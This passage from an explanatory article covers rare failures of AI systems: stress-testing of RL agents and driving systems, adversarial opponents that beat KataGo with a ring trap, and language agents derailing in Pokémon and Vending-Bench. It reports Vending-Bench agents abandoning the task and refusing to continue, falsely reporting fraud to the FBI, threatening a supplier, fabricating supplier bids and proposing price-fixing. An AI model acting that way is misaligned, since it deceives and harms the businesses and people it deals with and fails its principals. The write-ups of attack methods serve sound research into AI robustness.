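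To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with importance sampling and 510,000 with random testing. For the racing car, they needed 750 and 11,000. These reductions in testing are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to account for every kind of failure, including those in conditions that the predictor rates as safe.

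A badly wrong predictor can make a single test misleading. Suppose it rates the awkward poses as the safest, so that they make up only 0.01% of the test. A fall from an awkward pose then has a weight of 100. A test of 10,000 episodes would include about one such pose, and the agent would not fall from an awkward pose in about 99% of tests. Most of the remaining tests would put the failure rate about 100 times too high. The average over many tests would still be correct, but a developer who runs one test would probably conclude that the agent is safer than it is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of rare language-model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage.

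Uesato and colleagues had some protection against it. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, and theirs also gave high risk scores to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running random tests alongside the predictor-based ones and relying on the random tests if they turn up several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

They also used the estimates to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at intervals during training. Reliability rose and fell over training, and the last version was not a safe choice. This fits with Rahn and colleagues' later finding that one update can make a steady walker fall. In 500,000 random episodes spread over the 50 versions, 36 versions never fell, so random testing could not rank those 36. With importance sampling, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. They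 chose the five humanoid agents for the search experiment in the same way, so an ordinary version from late in training may well fall more often than once in 110,000 episodes.

### Whether weaker agents fail in the same ways

The method assumes that the finished agent falls from the same kinds of pose as its weaker versions. The weaker versions can fall 1,000 times as often, provided the increase is the same for every pose, because the predictor would still rank the poses correctly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough if the finished agent's falls look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption seems to have held for their own agents. They ran 20 million random episodes to measure the humanoid's true failure rate, and the method's estimates would not have come so close to that rate if the predictor had missed a common kind of fall.

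*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the assumption more directly on another humanoid, by running the finished agent from about 10,700 starting poses taken from its training records. Of the poses that had caused a fall in training, 439 no longer did, while 406 poses that had been safe now caused one. By these figures, the finished agent fell from about 40% of the poses that had caused a fall before and about 4% of those that had not. A fall in training was therefore a strong warning sign, but more than half of the finished agent's falls came from poses with no fall on record. This agent fell in about 7% of episodes, so its failures were not rare, and some of the changes must be due to chance, because each pose was rerun only once.

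Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried the DeepMind search on three other agents: one that parked a car, one that controlled a walking humanoid and one that drove along a track. Each search method proposed 100 starting conditions. For the humanoid and the driving agent, they ran every condition ten times and counted it only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs, which excluded most chance lapses. The DeepMind search found about 13 failures in parking, 1 for the humanoid and 5 in driving, compared with about 1 in each for random testing. Their own method started from known training failures and altered them step by step to raise the predicted risk. Its most productive form found 27 failures in parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 in driving. After further training on the failures, the agents handled all of these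 conditions, so none was impossible.

They also tested a case where training failures were a poor guide. They trained new agents in easier environments, and the finished agents handled nearly all the conditions they had failed in during training. Rerunning 100 of those conditions produced only one or two failures per task. A predictor trained on failures and successes found about 3 failures in each task. Another predictor, trained on how close the agent had come to failing, such as how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road, found 3 in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. Near misses in training can evidently reveal a finished agent's weaknesses even when there are few outright failures to learn from.

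Developers make a similar assumption when they look for a robot's failures in a simulator. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* that failures in the simulator often do not occur in the target system. Their method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions separately for each group of similar scenarios. On tasks that included driving and robot manipulation, it found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of target tests.

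### Bad starting poses and the moment of the fall

A failure predictor identifies dangerous starting poses, but it cannot show when the humanoid loses its balance or which movement was the mistake. It would give the same score to two agents that fall from the same pose, even if one takes a bad first step and the other drifts slowly off balance for several hundred steps.

Xu and colleagues built a predictor that comes closer to modelling the lapse itself. It uses a world model, a network that learns how the agent and its environment behave, to predict how a whole episode will unfold from a given starting condition. On a driving task, this raised the predictor's score for ranking failures from 0.18 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It made almost no difference for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determined whether the agent kept its balance. *SafeFall* (2025) predicts falls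 while a humanoid robot is moving, using simulated runs with disturbances such as sensor drift and slipping feet.

In other searches, the program changes the environment itself. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that, on average, were about as good as people at finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze. They repeatedly altered the mazes to make the agents do worse, and found surprisingly simple layouts in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, even ones with quite different networks, also failed in many of these mazes.

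Some of these failures may not be lapses. Biagiola and Tonella point out that the search could produce mazes that would never have come up in training. Failures on those mazes may be more like the failures on altered Atari games than the humanoid's rare falls from ordinary poses. The failures also carry over from one agent to another, which suggests a weakness in what agents learn from such training.

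### Disturbances during an episode

An agent may also fail because of disturbances during an episode, such as a run of bad sensor readings. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause such disturbances in a simulator. The second agent is rewarded when the first agent fails, and at each step the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose is added to its reward. These logarithms sum to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the second agent learns to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

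*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The results became part of the evidence for certifying the system.

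In 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). In their simulations, another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which by the 3/n rule puts the collision rate below about 0.15%. After 1,000 training episodes, the stress-testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. That percentage measures how well the agent learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash.

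The agent also tended to repeat one pattern of errors, a problem called mode collapse. Warner and colleagues compared the agent with diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses the kind of generative model found in many image generators. The program draws sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats. This method caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but its errors were more varied and much more likely to occur. Of the nine collisions, four had become physically unavoidable by the end, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner. They also analyzed the stress-testing agent's collisions and found that the errors that mattered most came just before impact.

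Failure sampling has done well in simpler settings, where researchers can compare its output with failures from very large random tests. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that failure sampling matched the true distribution of failures better than earlier methods on five problems, one of which had 1,200 dimensions. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), failure sampling covered about 80% of the true failure distribution. The older cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst cases found so far, missed two prominent groups of failures in one scenario.

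None of these searches produces a failure rate by itself. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extends importance sampling from the starting condition to every step, so the disturbances in a test depend on the system's current state. On four simulated systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than random testing or earlier forms of importance sampling.

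Subset simulation can also estimate the rate. It works in stages, like the sampling that Eshra and colleagues applied to language models, and needs a graded measure of danger, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, to define each stage. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for the humanoid because they recorded only whether the agent fell. Engineers who test driverless cars say in *From Research to Practice* (2026) that they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a traffic scenario has many variables.

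A precise rate can still be wrong for real roads if the simulated traffic or sensor errors are unrealistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that the results carry over to real driving. Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor errors were as large as a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring them, so their collisions show what could happen within the specification but not how often.

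A driving system can also use a failure sampler while it is running. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a simulated car approaching an intersection. The car uses a fast version of the sampler to generate observation errors that could cause a crash in the current traffic, and it takes these errors into account when choosing its next action. It had fewer failures and fewer delays than a standard driving controller.

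## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge one kind of position

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Lee won game four, in which he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, the program then made a string of elementary errors and resigned. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, traced the defeat to AlphaGo's reply at move 79. At that point the program estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate did not plunge until about move 87.

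David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, remarked that internal evaluations alone rarely find weaknesses of this kind. It is also hard to tell from a single loss whether AlphaGo would have mishandled every position like the one Lee created or had made a mistake it would usually have avoided. DeepMind never released the program, so nobody outside the company could replay the position many times to find out. Researchers could do this with KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019 and that became the strongest publicly available Go program.

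### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then explores likely continuations and uses the results to correct the network's initial estimates. Each position it examines counts as one visit. KataGo learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

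Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. This opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. It began with random play and would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so they started it against an old, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search. It needed no record of earlier failures, unlike the predictor that found the humanoid's falls.

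The first weakness the opponent found was easy to fix. When KataGo played without search, the opponent could get it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has proved much harder to remove. Training this second opponent took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

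### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point that touches it. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around some enemy stones.

The winning opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. The small group has few empty points next to it, so KataGo could capture it in time and save the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) points out that this defence is easy to teach to novices. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the opponent takes the last empty point next to the ring and removes the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

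For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring. AlphaGo's estimate also fell too late, but by then Lee had played a brilliant move. KataGo's opponent needs no brilliant moves, and extra search only partly makes up for the bad estimate:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
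|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. A measured rate of 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits is also well beyond ordinary use, because it takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The opponent plays badly against anyone else, and most amateurs beat it. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. But these programs have the same weakness, and a person can adapt to them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the paper's authors, studied records of the opponent's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against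 a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

Pelrine even used the ring trap to win after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. In ordinary play, the best human needs a start of two stones to compete with KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against KataGo with that start. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes a cautious final game in which Shin avoided fights and secured territory.

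### Why ratings miss the weakness

Go programmers usually measure strength with Elo ratings, which reduce each player's results to one number. If a player's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games out of eleven, and a player rated 2,000 points above loses about one game in 100,000. The formula assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the ring-building opponent, and that opponent beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can fit all three results. If its games against people put the ring-building opponent 2,000 points below KataGo, the formula would predict that it beats KataGo about once in 100,000 games, but it wins about 97 in 100.

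Ratings from ordinary play don't reflect this weakness because no player in the pool deliberately sets the trap. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on about two million games between KataGo networks, and warns that this may leave them "mildly inflated". If a dangerous ring appears by chance in one of these games, either network may misjudge it, so the mistakes should roughly cancel out over many games.

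Even if only one network had the weakness, its rating would barely fall. Suppose that one ordinary game in 10,000 was decided by a surrounded ring and the network lost every one of them. Its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, or about 0.07 Elo points between evenly matched players, which is far too small to notice.

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place because the opponent that each version trains against, which would win more by exploiting them, has the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues also found that weaknesses changed during KataGo's training. An opponent trained against an early version did poorly against later ones, and the opponent that beat the final version did poorly against the early one. A list of the early version's failures would therefore probably not have included the ring trap.

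### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-picked positions in which the ring trap was already under way. Wu added more positions as players found new forms of the trap, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

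Tseng and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the first study, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For each defended program, they trained new opponents to beat it. The table shows the results of the strongest ring-building opponents and the computation spent on each, as a share of that spent on the program it attacked.

| Program | Opponent's share of computation | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
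|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10% | 97% | – |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The 10% in the first row replaces the earlier estimate of 14%. Win rates rose against the networks trained on hand-picked positions, but KataGo was not necessarily getting worse, because each network faced a different opponent. Still, an extra year of practice on the trap had clearly not removed the weakness.

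The December 2023 network also had a new weakness that involved no ring. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo places a stone that lets the opponent capture two stones, after which KataGo would need to take one back. The opponent arranges the board so that Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids, and the gift would gain it nothing even without the rule. After training with 6% of KataGo's computation, this opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched more. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, suggests that the consequences may lie just too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

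The second defence simulated an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent until its win rate levelled off, then trained the opponent to beat the improved KataGo. The opponent supplied 18% of KataGo's practice games, a far larger share than in Wu's training. After each round, KataGo beat the opponents it had already met in nearly every game, as long as it searched at least a little. But after the opponent trained once more, it won 90% of its games. The 90% presumably refers to games with less search than in the table, since the same opponent won 59% at 4,096 visits.

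Its training used 26% as much computation as the defended program's. KataGo's original training accounts for 77% of the defended program's total, so the percentage makes the attack look more efficient than it was. Another opponent, which had taken no part in the nine rounds, was trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the retraining had made some attacks much harder.

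The retraining also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues found that at 4,096 visits the original KataGo beat the retrained one 66% of the time, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Someone choosing between them by rating would choose the original, which loses 97% of its games to the first ring-building opponent.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used. These networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so they might learn to evaluate a group's safety from local patterns and fail to detect that a large group closes on itself. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with this design, and it reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of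 three games against professionals. A retrained opponent still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original opponent, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

This makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, but the test was less demanding than the others. The new program had received about a fortieth of the original KataGo's training, and its opponent used more than four times as much. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions.

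### Networks released since 2024

Some later designs do better on rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The paper reports that this network plays more strongly and handles circular patterns better. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as more robust but still vulnerable to a set of ring positions.

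In spring 2026 KataGo adopted two strong new networks that an outside contributor had trained with support from a company called ZhiziGo, and by September its public training had moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" from the new design in its announcement *Transformers are here*. That could include misreads of circular groups, but nobody appears to have published a test in which a freshly trained opponent attacks these networks. Until someone does, a better rating is weak evidence of a fix, for the reasons given above. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still includes circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

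In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark in Chinese, does not name the method. Ke described a weak program that beat strong ones and humans who then copied it. This closely matches the ring trap, but he may have been describing the results from 2023.

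### Triggered lapse or missing concept

The ring weakness is a triggered lapse because it is rare in ordinary play but causes failure almost every time an opponent sets the trap. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo for about three years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The opponent wins 97% of games and has almost no other way to win, so KataGo fails in at least about 97% of the games in which the trap is fully set.

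Tseng and colleagues write instead that, even after training on many examples, the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. On this view, KataGo fails on rings because it lacks a concept, the same reason that the Atari agents failed to rescue the joey in *Kangaroo*. The failure looks intermittent only because rings are rare.

The retraining results support this. After nine rounds, KataGo could handle every version of the trap it had encountered, but it still failed when the opponent changed details such as the small group inside the ring. These versions look almost alike to a person, and one defence works against all of them. A program with a general concept of a ring should not need to learn each version separately. Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, also reported that most of the improvement from the early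 repair was in positions a few moves from the capture. A player who made the ring's loss inevitable much earlier could probably still win.

KataGo does have the relevant skill, which is saving groups. It rescues threatened groups and captures surrounded stones better than any human. In other positions, it routinely makes the kind of move that would save the ring, capturing a few nearly surrounded stones. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same parts. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits a specific error in an otherwise working method for judging groups better than it fits a general inability to judge them.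 More search also helps, which would be surprising if KataGo had no way to work out the right move.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with "one or two bugs" that further training could remove. Or it might have so many small errors that someone could always train a new opponent to exploit one. The gift attack and the repeated return of the ring trap favour the second possibility. But the defences made some attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a wide enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

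"Triggered lapse" seems to describe the original KataGo better, because before 2022 nobody would have listed saving rings as a separate skill. Testers who now know about rings can include them in a test, and a program that fails nearly all of them will appear to lack a skill. The label also fits the later networks less well. The trap beats the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits only slightly more than half the time.

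How often KataGo loses a ring of stones depends on its opponents, and they don't seem to need expert skill to set the trap. The forum thread on Pelrine's wins mentions a 5 kyu player, a middling amateur, who reported exploiting the weakness successfully.

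## Language models that lose their way during long games and simulated businesses

KataGo evaluates the actual board at every move, so a mistake on one move does not distort its evaluation of the next position. A language agent instead relies on a text describing its situation. At each step, a program called a harness gives the language model this text, carries out the action the model chooses, and adds the result to the text. Late in a long run, much of the text is the model's own plans, summaries and notes, and a false statement in them can still affect its actions hours later.

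### Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Pokémon Blue*

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began live-streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game in which the player trains creatures to fight, navigates mazes and caves, and tries to become champion of the Pokémon League. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete runs, the first taking 813 hours and the second 406.5. The model alone may not explain the improvement, because Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run and used the finished version throughout the second.

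Gemini had trouble reading the screen, so the harness took most of the information from the game's memory and passed it on as text. Gemini could also call a pathfinder, another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro instructed to work out a route and check it against the map. The pathfinder found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. It was especially useful where the exit looked close but required a long detour, a layout that often trapped the main agent. The pathfinder solved one such puzzle, a floor of spinning tiles, on its first attempt.

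When its creatures were low on health or had few uses of their moves left, Gemini's reasoning sometimes repeated over and over that it had to heal them or escape. Google calls this "agent panic". The term describes the text and the behaviour, and doesn't imply that the model felt anything. In some of these stretches, the agent stopped calling the pathfinder. This happened often enough for viewers in the stream's chat to notice.

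Forgetting the pathfinder is a lapse, since the agent used it well at other times. Low health may have triggered the lapse, but Google reports only an apparent correlation between the panicky text and worse reasoning. It doesn't report how often the agent dropped the pathfinder in danger or in safety. An experimenter could test this by saving the game before a dangerous stretch and replaying it many times, sometimes with the creatures at full health and sometimes with their health nearly gone.

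The finishing times don't show any of this. In *Pokémon Blue*, when all the player's creatures faint, the player loses half their money and returns to the nearest healing centre, so a lapse usually delays the player but doesn't end the game.

### False notes and impossible goals

The harness replaced the record of Gemini's actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game spreads through several of these records. Correcting it could take a very long time, presumably because fixing one record left the same error in the others.

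While playing *Pokémon Blue*, Gemini spent many hours trying to find tea or hand it over, although the game has no such item. A thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, and Gemini had probably picked this up from text about them. It also tried walking into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move. At other times, it deliberately let all its creatures faint to get back to a healing centre instead of walking out of a dungeon.

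To catch such errors, the harness included another copy of Gemini that criticized the agent's play every 25 turns and tried to point out false beliefs. But Google attributes some of the fixations to this critic. It read the same context as the agent, including any false notes, so it had little basis for recognizing them as false.

Gemini played the second run under instructions to act as if it had never seen the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. It then avoided several false memories from other Pokémon games. Google suspects the instructions also kept it from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

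### A vending machine with $500 in the bank

Two playthroughs with different harnesses are too few to show how much an agent's results vary. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) ran each model five times on the same task, managing a simulated vending machine. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second agent, the sub-agent, fills the machine and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula works out each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold goods.

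Each part of the job is easy, and a person who tried it for five hours with no preparation made a profit. The table compares that person with six of the nine models, all of which newer models have since replaced.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
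| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean of $2,218 was more than twice the person's result, but only three of its five runs made money. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three good runs must have averaged about $3,370, and the overall mean is far from both groups' averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean was above the starting $500 because of a single good run. Its other four runs failed within a few days without selling anything.

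A model's lowest net worth across its runs is also an unreliable measure of these failures, because an agent that gives up early loses only $2 a day and keeps most of its $500. Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have the highest minimum of all the models, although each had at least one run without a sale. Those runs are easy to see in the number of units sold. The person's minimum can't be compared with the models' because it comes from one run and theirs come from five.

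### How a misread delivery date ended two runs

Backlund and Petersson found that most failures began the same way. After placing an order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because the goods were not in storage. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery notice or checking again later.

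In Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent also got a rule wrong. It wrote that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. The run then went as follows:

- At message 190, the agent searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine system failure. Three messages later, it emailed an executive team that did not exist.
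- At message 245, it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation went on charging the daily fee.
- At message 311, it reported the fee as an unauthorized charge.
- At message 359, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".
- At message 391, it refused to go on, because the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement.

The run continued to message 1,076. The harness repeatedly prompted the agent to use its tools, and the agent replied with legal notices or nothing. By its own count, the agent had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

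The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. The agent tried to find someone who could sort it out, and later failed at the more basic task of calling a tool. A model has to write tool requests in an exact format, and o3-mini had done so earlier in the run. Now it wrote that it would use the tool to move on to the next day, but never made the request. After a reminder from the harness to use its tools, it wrote almost the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

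Failing to format a request is a clear example of a lapse, because the agent had the skill. But the failures in this run cannot have been independent. About half of the 1,300 messages were reminders, which leaves roughly 650 attempts. If each attempt had even an independent 1% chance of getting the format right, the agent would have recovered within 650 attempts more than 99.8% of the time. Each failed attempt became part of the text the model read before the next one, which probably made another failure more likely. Later experiments measured this effect directly.

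A few agents did recover. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 700 messages later, it was writing pleas for something to do and passages about "existential dread". It then began writing a story about itself, in which the agent listlessly checked its inbox. At message 1,081, it found a delivery email that had arrived after its attempt to fill the machine. It had the sub-agent fill the machine again and made some sales.

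This recovery suggests that the model could work out the order of events all along and that its first error was a lapse. But several models made the same error, which points to a shared weakness that appears whenever goods arrive after the morning. Both descriptions may be right, as with KataGo and its rings. Here, though, no opponent has to create the situation, because late deliveries are an ordinary part of the business.

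Net worth also doesn't measure the harm an agent might do to other people. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had kept its $272.50 without sending the goods. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened the deadline it gave from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 and threatening legal annihilation. The score isn't reduced for a false accusation or a false report to the FBI, but either could cost a real company far more than a few days' fees.

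### Whether a full context window was to blame

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Backlund and Petersson gave the agents only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, so the oldest messages dropped out of longer runs. The agents could save notes, but Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never reread any of them.

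For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this window filled with the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet's window filled on day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. They also tried GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. They concluded that long inputs alone could not explain the failures.

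The correlation is fairly weak evidence, because each of its nine points is an average over five runs, and a full context window could have caused the failure in some of those runs. Individual runs are more informative. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 days, and its window took 51 days on average to fill, so this run probably went wrong while the early messages were still in the window.

A long history might impair an agent even before its context window is full. Google noticed that Gemini, which accepts more than a million tokens, tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its *Pokémon* history had grown well past 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

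Pressure from the daily fee does not seem to explain the failures either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

### Averages on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since made the task harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

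In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average of $11,181.87, according to the Japanese-language site TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly six times as much. In a competitive version, several agents sell at the same location. In one round that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

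The ranking uses only the average and omits the lowest result, which the 2025 paper also listed, so readers could not tell from the ranking whether one run had collapsed. Andon Labs sometimes describes in words how much the runs varied. Its June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that all runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended in roughly the same range, well below the results of the older Opus 4.7.

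Recent models probably derail much less often. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a May 2026 summary of the benchmark, reports that the top models kept using their tools throughout the simulated year without getting worse. Five clean runs would not rule out occasional collapses, though, because a model that derails in one run out of five would still get through all five without derailing about a third of the time.

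Most of the recent concern is about agents that earn money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers. Fable 5 proposed price-fixing to its competitors and described the plan in its reasoning as "technically collusion". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The agents planned this kind of dishonesty to earn more, so it isn't a lapse. Like a lapse, though, it doesn't show in a bank balance, and the evidence for both comes from reading what the agents wrote.

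### Reading thousands of transcripts

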